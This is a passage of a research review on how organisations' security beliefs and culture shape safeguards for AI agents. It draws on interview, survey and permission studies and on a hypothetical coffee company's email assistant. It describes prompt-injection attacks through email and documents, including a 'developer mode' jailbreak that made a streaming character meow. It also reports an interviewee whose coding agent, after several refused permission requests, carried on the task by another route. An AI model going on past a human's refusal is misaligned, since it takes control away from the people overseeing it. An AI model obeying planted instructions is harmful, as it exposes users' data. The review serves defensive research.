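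Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two organisations and concluded that people weigh the burden of a security rule against its perceived benefit. Their willingness to make the effort is limited, like a budget. Slides on this work, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, add that the perceived burden matters more than any measurable one, and that it accumulates across tasks. After a morning of expired passwords and a slow login, a clerk at the coffee company may have less patience left for checking the assistant's outgoing mail. The study gives a plausible account of how compliance runs out, but 17 interviews are too few to establish how much effort an average employee will tolerate.

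A much larger study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), supports the general idea. It draws on 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with staff of one multinational company in Britain and the United States. Staff who couldn't work within the official rules often invented their own precautions, which the paper calls shadow security. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Yet 53 had found that security mechanisms blocked their main task, and 37 had written down passwords they seldom used.

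Policy required an encrypted memory stick, but one employee didn't have one, so they copied files to an unencrypted stick and deleted them afterwards. The employee broke the policy because they lacked the right equipment, but they deleted the files because this seemed like a reasonable substitute for encryption. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that it gives a false sense of security. This matters for the wider hypothesis because people may abandon a safeguard when it is inconvenient, but choose its replacement based on their folk model of security.

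In the same study, 57 participants said they absorbed security messages through their manager or colleagues, and 29 said managers decided who could have access to data. But the three managers in the sample said they had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that teams can develop their own "micro-cultures" this way, each with its own folk model. If the coffee company's sales manager and service manager each decide what the assistant may open, the assistant could end up with two different boundaries.

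The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did, and they all worked for one employer. *Fixing Security Together* (Kirlappos and Sasse, 2015) draws on a larger set of 208 interviews at two multinationals and distinguishes trust between an organisation and its staff from trust among staff. Trust among staff helps explain why a sensible person might lend a login to a new colleague. Thirteen people in the earlier study described sharing accounts, often because official access was slow to arrive. One new team member waited about four months for access and by then was about to leave.

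### Developers who knew better

The studies of software teams are closer to AI deployment because developers decide which data a program reads and what it checks. For *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Assal and Chiasson (2018) interviewed 13 developers in North America for about an hour each. Two of them also described a previous job, so the study covers 15 teams at 15 companies. The researchers divided development into six stages, from design to final testing, and judged how much attention each team paid to security at each stage. Six teams considered security at most stages. The other nine, which the paper calls "security inattentive", barely considered or ignored it.

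Some of the developers' reasoning resembles Wash's "big fish" model. A developer on one of the nine teams thought the team's applications were safe because the company was too small to interest attackers. Another gave security little attention because the team's embedded software didn't deal directly with outside users. A developer on one of the more careful teams assumed that the company's test suites must cover security, since otherwise the company "would have lots of problems".

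Only one team addressed security formally and carefully at the design stage, when threat modellers would normally draw a trust boundary. Two others discussed threats if a developer noticed something sensitive, such as a component that handled confidential data. Developers working this way would probably notice the coffee company's customer database. They might miss the wiki page on descaling, which contains no secrets but can still carry a stranger's text into the assistant.

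Other developers had accurate beliefs but didn't act on them. One had recently taken a course on attacks against web applications and tried the testing tools, but didn't use them at work because security wasn't a priority there. He said he could plead ignorance if he introduced an SQL injection flaw, but would have to answer for an ordinary bug. His previous team tested for security only before an external audit. When another developer asked about security, her managers said the company wasn't focusing on it at the time.

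Culture, meaning the norms a group shares and the behaviour it rewards or punishes, is hard to separate from individual belief because people learn their beliefs from colleagues. But one developer in the study had worked on both kinds of team, first on one of the six careful teams and then on one of the nine inattentive ones. His old team ran automated security checks on its code. At the new company he knew such tools existed, didn't trust his colleagues to use them, and said he certainly wasn't going to use them either. He was presumably much the same person with much the same knowledge in both jobs. One person's memory of a former employer is weak evidence, but it's the closest these studies come to changing the culture while keeping the individual constant.

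Assal and Chiasson also name staffing, budgets, outside pressure and experience of an incident as influences. One team began testing for security after a newly hired tester decided to try to break the product and found a serious flaw. Company size didn't seem to matter much, since the smallest company in the sample was among the careful ones. A second researcher independently coded 30% of the interview material and agreed with the first 91% of the time, so the classification is fairly reliable. But the sample is too small to estimate how common each pattern is, and each developer gave only one view of a team.

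*An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues, 2025) found similar priorities in interviews with 26 developers, architects, security engineers and project managers at 15 companies. Twenty-two agreed that security was important but came after functionality, and 18 said customers were a main influence on which security features got priority. Twenty relied on the security practices of popular frameworks and cloud providers. One of these 20 said that you never know what goes on inside, but believed the providers followed best practice, or "at least that's what I hope".

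Hermann and colleagues asked people to name important security features and recorded whether each came up immediately or only later. Fourteen people named authentication immediately, but only five named validation, which means checking incoming data. Eight more mentioned validation later. A software architect said validation is always required "at the system boundaries". This is correct, but the rule protects the coffee company only if someone counts the step from mailbox to model as a boundary.

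Threat modelling was more common here than in the 2018 study, and 17 of the 26 participants reported it. That could reflect progress, or the large number of participants from regulated fields such as cars, medicine and insurance. The researchers also recruited partly through their own networks. People who depended heavily on outside providers often limited their threat modelling to asking whether the provider's security features were sufficient. If a mail connector has a good login system, someone could answer yes without considering the mail it delivers.

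### A belief built into equipment

Companies built a belief about trust into their office networks. For years they put a firewall between their network and the internet and treated whatever was inside as fairly safe. File servers and internal websites often accepted requests because they came from an office address. An employee working from home used a VPN, an encrypted connection that made a laptop appear to be inside. The servers were already set up to rely on this perimeter, whether or not a new administrator believed in it.

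An intruder who got past the firewall could move from one machine to another with few checks. Google changed its approach after a serious attack that it disclosed in January 2010. Under its BeyondCorp design, which Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described in 2014, an employee gets no extra trust for being in a Google office. The company keeps an inventory of its devices and gives each one a certificate. A gateway in front of each application checks the person, the device and the application's own rules before allowing a request.

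The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the general idea into guidance in August 2020 with *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). It tells organisations not to trust a user or device merely because of its location on the network. One component, the policy engine, decides whether to allow access to a resource, and another enforces the decision. Access should last for one session and cover only what the task requires.

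Companies adopted zero trust slowly and in parts. In April 2024, the research firm Gartner reported that 63% of organisations had fully or partially implemented a zero-trust strategy, based on a survey of 303 security leaders. For most of these organisations, the strategy covered half or less of their systems. About a year earlier, Gartner had estimated that fewer than 1% of large enterprises had a mature and measurable programme. The two figures are compatible because "partially implemented" can describe very limited adoption. Both figures are more than two years old, and Gartner sells advice on the subject.

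In the same survey, 56% said they were pursuing zero trust mainly because people cited it as industry best practice. This counts against a simple theory in which beliefs lead to safeguards. A company can buy zero trust equipment because its competitors have it, even if its managers still think the office network is safe. It can also keep perimeter defenses that nobody trusts because replacing old servers costs too much.

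Zero trust wouldn't necessarily protect the coffee company's assistant either. The assistant uses a valid account to request the overnight mail from an approved server, and a gateway that checks both will let the stranger's message through. Strict limits on what the assistant's account can reach would still reduce the damage. But a security team could stop assuming that internal networks are safe and still assume that internal data is safe.

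### A year without an accident

Experience can reinforce mistaken beliefs, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown damage that the design didn't allow for. After each safe return, engineers and managers found reasons to treat that amount of damage as acceptable, and they judged the next flight by the new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that most of the people involved were following NASA's procedures, and that the standard could slip without anyone being reckless.

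Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quoted and recommended in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that suppliers and their customers let models take consequential actions based on untrusted output, see that it usually goes well, and then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of security. The *Secure By Design roundup* (2026), a newsletter on Adam Shostack's website, agreed and said people were starting to accept defences for AI that would be shocking anywhere else.

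How much should an uneventful year reassure the coffee company? Suppose the assistant clears the mail on 250 working days and nobody steals anything. If the risk is the same each day and the days are independent, the highest daily risk *p* that would still produce such a clean year 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^250 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.2%

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is below 1.2% a day. But a risk of exactly 1.2% would mean a 95% chance of at least one theft in the next year. The clean year rules out some very bad possibilities, such as a theft every week. However, the calculation assumes that somebody would notice a theft. If no attacker tried during the year, it also gives almost no evidence of how the assistant would respond to one who did.

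The comparison with the shuttle has limits. NASA's engineers could examine damaged seals after a flight, whereas a company may have no sign that its assistant nearly obeyed a planted instruction. An attacker may also wait until the assistant has access to something valuable, whereas no adversary chose when the shuttle's seals would fail. Both differences make the AI case look worse. However, models have become harder to fool, so a company that removes some checks may be responding sensibly to a better product.

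Nobody appears to have tested Rehberger's claim for AI deployment. He describes a pattern he sees in the industry, and Willison and the newsletter agree with him. A proper test would follow a group of companies for a year or two, recording what their agents may do, which actions need approval and what staff think the risk is. If normalisation is happening, companies should relax their checks after months without incidents, even when the model hasn't changed and nobody is pressing them to save money. Studies of how individuals approve an agent's actions could show a related habit, but an employee approving actions more quickly over time doesn't mean the company has changed its standard.

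### What carries over to AI deployment

Wash's study is the best source on how security beliefs shape behavior, but it is probably the weakest guide to how large the effect is. The home users he studied acted on their own beliefs and lived with the results. At the coffee company, a developer may understand prompt injection well while a buyer chooses a product without the controls the developer wants. Wash's participants had also heard about viruses for years, whereas a clerk who started using an agent last month may have only a vague idea of how it could go wrong. In that case, Wash and Rader's finding about weak beliefs would be more relevant than Wash's eight models.

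The password research should apply well to safeguards that interrupt people, such as approval prompts. It applies less to limits that work in the background. If the software lets the assistant write only to the address on a customer's record, the clerks spend no effort on that rule until it blocks a legitimate message. Then they could start working around it, as people did with password rules, perhaps by pasting the reply into a personal mail account.

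The findings about software teams probably apply best to agents, since many of the same kinds of people now build them under similar deadlines. But agents have attracted far more publicity than embedded software did, so executives may ask about their security without prompting from developers. The main lesson from the perimeter's history is that change can be slow. More than a decade after Google began replacing its perimeter, most companies with a zero-trust strategy had applied it to half their systems or less, even though they had a published design to copy.

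The coffee company's best response depends on whether belief or culture matters more. If its developer connected the mailbox because nobody had pointed out that strangers can write to it, an hour with a diagram might be enough. The developer who took the security course had already had that kind of training, and it didn't change how he tested his code. For someone in his position, the company would have to allow time for the work and treat a missing check as a bug.

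## Interviews with people who build and defend AI systems

Before language models became common, researchers were already asking people who build AI systems about security. Interviews are the most direct way to find out what developers trust and why, because the interviewer can follow up on vague answers. But most available studies cover people whose jobs differ from those of the coffee company's staff, or focus on chatbots rather than agents.

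### Machine-learning practitioners before chatbots

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Adversarial machine learning covers attacks such as poisoning, in which someone plants false examples in the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the model misjudges it. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. Participants drew their own system on a shared digital whiteboard and marked where somebody might attack it. The interviewers then described particular attacks and asked how each might work against that system. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says that the COVID-19 pandemic moved them online, so the year is probably wrong.)

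Of the 14 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, but only six had comparable training in security. Participants often confused attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. One started out discussing evasion and ended up discussing who had the company's keys. Another took a "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python package, when the interviewers meant a hidden pattern that a model has learned to respond to. A third thought that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the training data, although submitting data as an ordinary user may be enough. The coffee company's manager would make much the same mistake by assuming that an attacker has to break into the mail server to reach the assistant.

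Thirteen of the 15 mentioned a conventional defence such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that would make an attack on the model harder, but they had often adopted it for reasons other than preventing attacks. Some, for example, retrained their models to improve accuracy or had people check the results.

Seven participants doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry out such attacks, and four thought dealing with them was somebody else's job. One participant, who worked on a product that let users upload images, wasn't worried about poisoning because they had seen few attempts to abuse the feature. This is the same reasoning as trusting the coffee company's assistant after a year without a theft. But another participant, from a cybersecurity company, had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, though the criminals probably didn't know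 that researchers had a name for what they were doing.

Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that practitioners worried most about model theft and poisoning, according to Bieringer and colleagues. A 2023 study by Mink and colleagues found that practitioners lacked educational material on such attacks and motivation from their employers, and tended to leave the subject to the security or IT staff, according to *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

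People in these early studies often trained their own models, so they had some control over the training data, and many of the attacks took technical skill. The coffee company instead buys a model that somebody else trained, and a stranger can attack its assistant by writing an email in ordinary English. Eleven of Bieringer and colleagues' participants described their projects as a sequence of steps rather than as a single model. That habit would still be useful, because someone who thinks that way has a better chance of noticing the step where email passes from the mailbox to the assistant.

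### Independent agent developers in China

For their own study, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 28 Chinese developers who had each built at least one agent independently. They asked how the developers understood security and privacy, what they did about them and what got in the way. The researchers advertised on the social media services Rednote and WeChat and asked contacts to suggest others. Eighty people answered a screening questionnaire, and all 28 who qualified took part. Only one participant had a background in security or privacy.

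The interviews took place by video and lasted 35 to 80 minutes, with an average of 40. Four researchers each coded the same four transcripts, agreed on a set of codes and divided up the remaining transcripts. They didn't calculate how often they agreed, arguing that such statistics don't suit this kind of analysis. Many qualitative researchers share that view, but without the statistics a reader can't tell whether two people would have classified the same answer in the same way. Bieringer and colleagues did measure agreement, and their score was 0.71 for transcripts and 0.85 for drawings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

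Only one of the 28 developers brought up prompt injection on their own, comparing it to traditional attacks on databases. Eight recognised that outsiders could attack an agent, for instance with specially written prompts. One of them had seen this happen to an on-screen character that responded to viewers' comments. A viewer typed "developer mode", told the character that it was a cat and ordered it to meow 100 times, and it started meowing. The figure of one in 28 therefore reflects what came to mind first and understates what the developers knew. Another participant had learned to counter prompt injection through company training, which suggests that developers with corporate experience may know more.

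The developers thought mostly about harm that their users would notice, such as wrong answers or unsafe replies to children. Zhang and colleagues say the developers mistook model limitations for security and privacy risks. This seems a little harsh, since someone who builds an app for children has good reason to worry about what it tells them. The more serious problem is that these concerns leave out people who might write to the agent to misuse it.

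Ten developers shifted responsibility to platforms, other suppliers or users. Nine postponed security and privacy work until the product had grown or faced a concrete threat. Twenty-one rarely read documents such as privacy policies before connecting an outside service. One said reading the document would make no difference, because the service was necessary anyway.

Thirteen sent users' data to outside services or stored it without encryption. The paper counts these together, but a developer who uses a supplier's model over the internet has to send it some data, whereas leaving a database unencrypted is usually avoidable.

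Ten developers restricted their agents to fixed workflows to make their behaviour more reliable, but this could also limit what an attacker can make an agent do. The retraining that Bieringer and colleagues heard about was likewise a plausible safeguard adopted for reasons unrelated to attackers.

All of these counts come from people working without a security department, a legal team or a manager who might delay a launch. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone developing agents inside companies or start-ups, although their discussion of limitations mentions some founders of small start-ups. The study therefore shows that agent developers can hold these beliefs, but not how common the beliefs are in enterprises. The coffee company's developer could share them and still have a colleague who insists on checking who can write to the mailbox.

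### Worrying about what leaves

Interviews support the idea that leakage is the danger people in companies think of most readily. In *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 19 software practitioners in several countries described how they used AI tools at work between April and August 2024. They were commonly concerned about leaks of source code and other confidential data, and about copyright infringement. One participant, who handled private government data, replaced the real values with letters and numbers before giving anything to a model. Others removed the core logic from their code or used tools that worked offline.

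*LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) describes a similar habit among thirteen early adopters, who got help without revealing sensitive data by using generalised prompts or leaving out project details.

Choosing carefully what to paste was a sensible way to use a chatbot in 2024. A developer who pasted in all the text the model received had a chance to read it first, and mainly had to decide what to reveal. Careful pasting doesn't protect against emails and files that an agent fetches itself.

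Later studies show that concern about leakage has lasted. At a one-day summit on 15 September 2025, ten practitioners from eight companies discussed the security of software supply chains, the outside code and tools that go into a product. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies mostly addressed worries about data retention with zero-retention policies, isolated environments and legal reviews. Three researchers took notes, and the participants checked the finished report. It doesn't attribute remarks to anyone, so readers can't tell whether one person or all ten held a given view.

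Leaders at critical infrastructure operators also described data leaking through tools their employers hadn't approved. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organisations reported unapproved use of AI, and the exception said it had blocked such tools early and comprehensively. Participants described people using public chatbots interactively, and the researchers found no evidence of unapproved agents. When staff use AI this way, it makes sense for an organisation to worry first about what they type into the chatbot.

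Security staff also worry about leakage. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. Almost all of them agreed that a company could easily reduce the risk of leakage by running a model on its own machines, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their centres. Convenience, cost or model quality may have mattered more than this safeguard.

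Hosting a model in-house keeps data away from the model's supplier, but the coffee company's assistant would still receive strangers' emails. One participant, whose job was to test defences by attacking them, similarly said that a model on a company's own server was still a target.

The interview questions may have made leakage more prominent. Thurner and colleagues gave their participants a list of five risks that included data leakage but not prompt injection. Pan and colleagues asked about security and privacy together, which brings confidential data to mind. Participants might have described different fears if they had been asked who can write to the things their model reads.

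### Why people trust a supplier

Some developers think large suppliers are safer. One of Pan and colleagues' participants preferred apps from larger companies because they often protected privacy better. Another pointed to Microsoft's assurances about how its coding assistant handled users' code. Six developers in Zhang and colleagues' study added no server-side controls of their own because they assumed reputable services were secure by default.

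Others trusted suppliers because they saw no alternative. Some of the developers in China couldn't run a suitable model themselves and felt they had to rely on a major provider. Pan and colleagues also found developers who doubted suppliers' promises not to train on their data, since they had no way to check. A researcher who asked only which supplier people used might not be able to tell these groups apart, but education would probably affect them differently. A developer who believes the supplier is secure might act differently after learning it isn't, while one who already has doubts may need a cheaper alternative.

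An employer's approval can also reassure people. Eleven of Pan and colleagues' 19 participants thought that companies should manage the risks of AI tools, and one felt less concerned when the company took responsibility. Leaving this to the company is reasonable if someone there has examined the tool. But at the coffee company, the clerks might assume that the buyer had checked the assistant, while the buyer had looked only at where the supplier stores data.

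Security staff were much more sceptical. All but one of Thurner and colleagues' participants distrusted the companies that supply language models, and some worried that a supplier could misconfigure its systems and expose customers' data. The belief that an approved supplier is safe may therefore be common among developers but rare among security staff. These studies are too small and too different from one another to confirm this.

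Companies can also acquire AI without making a separate decision to trust it. For *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) interviewed six security specialists from banks and consulting firms about how they used AI to gather and interpret information about attackers. One consultant said clients often adopted AI features because they came bundled with products the clients already had. Many of these features stayed switched off or in a test environment. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify AI features inside existing products as a risk, because a product can gain abilities that nobody assessed when the organisation approved it.

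In most of these interviews, trusting a supplier meant trusting it to look after data. Participants at the supply-chain summit came closer to the coffee company's problem. Some said their companies blocked or tightly limited connectors based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools and data. They worried that a tool that pulls in code or documents from internal repositories adds to the supply chain in a way that is hard to see.

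### Worrying about what arrives

Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection and data poisoning off their list because they wanted to discuss the consequences of using language models rather than particular attacks. Many participants raised these attacks anyway, so the researchers added a separate discussion of them to their results. One analyst warned that prompt injection could completely take over some models and that no reliable defence existed. A tester had found a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that exposed every employee's salary.

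The contrast between "many" of these participants and the single developer in Zhang and colleagues' study probably partly reflects a better understanding of the problem among security staff, because people who investigate attacks for a living are used to thinking about attackers. It may also reflect differences between the interviews. The security staff had 79 minutes on average, nearly twice as long as the developers, and had come specifically to discuss language models in security work. The two groups can't be compared numerically because the paper uses words such as "many" rather than exact counts for most of its themes.

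One security engineer rated the risk of attack as high for publicly accessible models and lower for private applications. The engineer is partly right, since fewer people can type into a private application, but the coffee company's assistant is private too. Even security specialists may still judge AI products by the old idea that an internal network is safe.

Participants' preferred remedy for invented answers was to give the model better context, which most thought would reduce its mistakes. Retrieval came up in almost all the interviews, although only one participant reported using it. Adding context this way could also bring in more outside text, and security logs and suspicious emails contain text that attackers have written or influenced. One participant's centre had built a language model application to examine more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filters. Such a tool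 is meant to read hostile messages, so its designers need to limit what the model can do after reading one.

Participants relied on human review while expecting it to get worse. Most wanted a person to check a model's output before it took effect. They also rated over-reliance as the highest risk, and a few admitted that they didn't always check. One manager expected people to skip a review because the model had been right before, and to keep skipping it until the model was making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

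The finance specialists mostly feared data poisoning. One team leader would not use AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against poisoning and manipulation of the model. The specialists also said that auditors would reject a decision nobody could explain. A bank might therefore leave an AI feature switched off because its security team fears attackers, auditors, or both. Karaosman and colleagues also surveyed 14 people, but some percentages differ between the paper's abstract and its results section, so the interviews are the better evidence.

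People at the supply-chain summit already treated code from outside projects as potentially hostile. They discussed cutting off a build job's outbound network access once it has downloaded the code it needs, which they considered more reliable than reputation scores or policies alone. The coffee company could apply the same principle to its assistant's outgoing mail.

But the summit also produced a suggestion that junior engineers use agents only for read-only tasks. This would stop their agents from changing code, which seems to have been the aim. However, a planted instruction could still corrupt an agent's answer, and the corrupted answer would end up in the code if the engineer copied it there.

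*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 questionnaires collected from staff at one technology company in May 2025. Respondents wanted assistants that could understand the whole repository, including project files and documentation, and eventually agents that could manage the entire development process. The published results include almost nothing about data leaving the company or hostile text reaching the assistant. The main questions were about motivation, productivity and desired features, so the results don't show that respondents trusted everything in their repositories. But giving assistants the wider access they wanted would require someone else at the company to consider who could write to all those files.

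| Study | What participants relied on | Fear of data leaving | Fear of hostile data arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, software practitioners | Larger suppliers, company rules and their own editing of prompts | Yes, a main concern | Not among the common concerns |
| Zhang and colleagues, independent developers | Large platforms and their own good intentions | Yes, for 15 of 28 | One raised prompt injection unprompted |
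| Thurner and colleagues, security operations staff | In-house hosting and checks by colleagues | Yes, but most thought it manageable | Yes, many raised it unprompted |
| Karaosman and colleagues, finance security specialists | Established detection rules more than new AI features | Yes, through unapproved use of public models | Yes, mostly as data poisoning |
| Rahman and colleagues, supply-chain practitioners | Contracts, legal review and isolated environments | Yes | Yes for outside code, and some concern about connectors |
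| Vukovic and colleagues, coding-assistant users | The repository, which they wanted tools to read in full | Hardly discussed | Hardly discussed |

### The people researchers have rarely asked

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up few interviews with developers who build agents inside companies, and none that asked them mainly about which data an agent should trust. Trade publications or companies' own research may contain others. Between February and May 2026, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) interviewed 20 professionals at 12 organisations, all of whom built agents for software engineering. It aimed to describe how they develop agents rather than what they believe about attackers.

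*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small German company's system, which is much like the coffee company's. It processes customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports, using language models for some of the work. Its data-flow diagram has 10 processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows, so a reviewer could easily overlook one flow.

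The researchers applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI systems and compared the results with a widely used list of ten risks for language-model applications. The methods found different threats and were of limited help with risks from suppliers and human behaviour. Seven members of the development team then read a summary and rated the methods, partly on whether they revealed threats the team would probably have missed.

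This is useful for choosing a method, but it reveals little about the developers' own mental models, because the researchers did the analysis and showed developers the answers before asking for their opinions. Giving each developer a blank copy of the diagram first and asking where the trust boundaries belonged would have been informative. If all seven had left the arrow from email to model unmarked, that would be direct evidence that they saw no trust boundary there, which is the belief that matters most here.

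Security chiefs are only slightly better represented. Thurner and colleagues spoke to four chief information security officers, and Karaosman and colleagues to two information security officers, but mainly about AI for security work. Neither group of researchers asked in detail how a security officer would decide whether a sales or service team may connect an agent to its mailbox. Buyers, who may choose the product before anyone in security sees it, are almost absent from these studies.

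### How far the interviews can be taken

Interviews can reveal reasoning that a company's settings don't show, such as an employee's expectation that a poisoner would first break into Google's cloud. They can also reveal confusion over words. One participant heard "backdoor" and thought of Python packages, so a warning about backdoored models might lead this person to carefully review only the company's software libraries.

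Omissions are harder to interpret. A developer who doesn't mention prompt injection may never have heard of it, may consider it too obvious to mention, or may know it by another name. Bieringer and colleagues described specific attacks towards the end of their interviews, much as Wash used hypothetical scenarios. This helps to distinguish people who forgot a danger from people who misunderstood it.

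The counts are a poor guide to how common a belief is. One of Zhang and colleagues' 28 developers mentioned prompt injection. Even if the 28 had been chosen at random, the true share of developers who would mention it could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18% (the 95% confidence interval). But they had volunteered, mostly through a single social media service.

Several of the research teams stopped when new interviews no longer produced new themes. This suggests that they had heard the most common ideas, but it doesn't mean they had heard everything. Suppose one practitioner in ten holds a particular belief. The chance that it is missing from 15 randomly chosen interviews is

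0.9^15 ≈ 21%

Volunteers recruited through the researchers' own contacts may be more alike than a random group, which would make a gap more likely. Bieringer and colleagues first approached two large multinationals, and both refused after internal risk assessments. Companies that refuse may well have different security practices from those that agree.

None of these studies can show that a belief causes someone to choose a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues match developers' beliefs to their practices and argue that limited awareness of attacks leads to improvised protection. That is plausible, but the developers described their beliefs and practices in the same interview and, as with Wash's home users, may have been justifying choices made for other reasons. Nine developers also cited a lack of time, money or computing power, which could explain the same practices.

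Thurner and colleagues recorded whether each claim came from experience or imagination, so they could tell that nearly everyone recommended retrieval but almost nobody had used it. A researcher could do the same with safeguards for agents by asking to see the setting that limits outgoing mail instead of asking whether the company believes in limiting it. Permission studies, such as the one by Salerno and colleagues, cover a separate question, which is how people supervise an agent once it is running.

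## How people supervise agents: permission studies and experiments

Before the coffee company's assistant sends a reply, it could show the clerk a draft and wait for a click on "allow" or "deny". This safeguard, called runtime approval, is common in agent products. It only works if the person deciding recognises a bad request, and that person may have forty more messages to clear. Some researchers have asked people how they handle these requests. Others have shown people a dangerous request and counted how many noticed the danger. People appear less reliable in the second kind of study.

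### What software practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, 13 of whom worked for companies with more than 500 staff. They used the interviews to build a survey, which 115 people completed. After a screening question, 107 respondents went on to the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited volunteers through industry contacts, Reddit and social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about agents.

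Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Some could follow what the agent produced but not how it decided what to do or what happened to their data. A respondent who checks an agent's output every day could honestly report full understanding without knowing what the agent had read.

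In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). When asked about changes over time, 33.6% said they had become less careful. Yet in another part of the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Both answers could be sincere, since a person can care about permissions in general and still click through requests after seeing many of them.

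Deadlines also reduced attention. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and consciously choosing to read nothing, test the result and ship it.

Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. Another interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A clerk who refuses to let an assistant email a customer spreadsheet could face the same problem if the assistant then pastes the records into the body of a message.

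### Reading treated as a leak

Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of permission. This preference doesn't show that they think reading is harmless, because even someone who understands prompt injection very well would rather let an agent read a file than delete one.

Salerno and colleagues found that 61.7% of participants would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information. Both are things people wouldn't want others to see, and interviewees reasoned similarly. One decided whether to use an agent based on whether they were willing to share the data, and worried less about what happened "under the hood" once a project seemed safe to share. Another wanted to know where their code went and whether a supplier might train a model on it.

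By that test, a public web page is about the safest thing an agent can read because it contains nothing to leak, even though it is one of the riskier things to read when it comes to planted instructions. Refusing an agent access to email happens to protect against both leaks and planted instructions, but the coffee company bought its assistant to read email.

The survey is weak evidence that practitioners don't know about hostile text. Salerno and colleagues report no question about instructions hidden in the files, pages or messages that an agent reads, so respondents had little opportunity to mention them. The researchers took the answer options from recurring themes in the interviews, which suggests that few interviewees raised the subject, though the researchers also left out some findings to keep the survey short. Of the respondents, 26.2% watched which files their agent read, but they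 may have been looking for secrets rather than for text written by strangers.

Approval prompts also hide how what an assistant reads can affect what it does. When a prompt shows only a reply, the clerk approving it has no reason to think about what the assistant read an hour earlier.

The products may also teach people to worry less about letting agents read files. Twelve of the 18 interviewees used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it asks for approval before running commands or changing files, but not before reading them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's engineers still treat what the agent reads as a risk. In auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with automated checks, a separate program scans that content for planted instructions. But a user who sees prompts for writing and none for reading could reasonably infer that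 only writing needs thought.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

The figure Kim and colleagues cite, that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, comes from the same post, by Anthropic's John Hughes. The post dates from about 24 March 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode, and the blog gu-log (2026) was discussing the post by 26 March. Hughes doesn't say which users the figure covers, over what period, or how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, put the rate at 97%.

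Anthropic presents these figures as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. That may be right, but an approval rate can't show it. The rate depends on the share of requests that are dangerous (*d*), the share of those that users catch (*c*), and the share of harmless requests that users refuse anyway (*f*), perhaps because they have changed their minds.

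approval rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*)

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. They would approve 96.9% of all requests if they caught every dangerous one and 97.0% if they caught none, so it would be hard to tell from the approval rate in Anthropic's logs whether users were catching dangerous requests.

Anthropic adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. So they are willing to refuse, but people can reject a plan because they'd prefer a different approach, and they have less to disagree with in a request to run the tests. The contrast is suggestive, but it would also appear if most commands were fine.

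Some users in Anthropic's data also avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In the survey, by contrast, 22.4% of respondents said they refused blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time. The two groups differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that survey respondents misreported.

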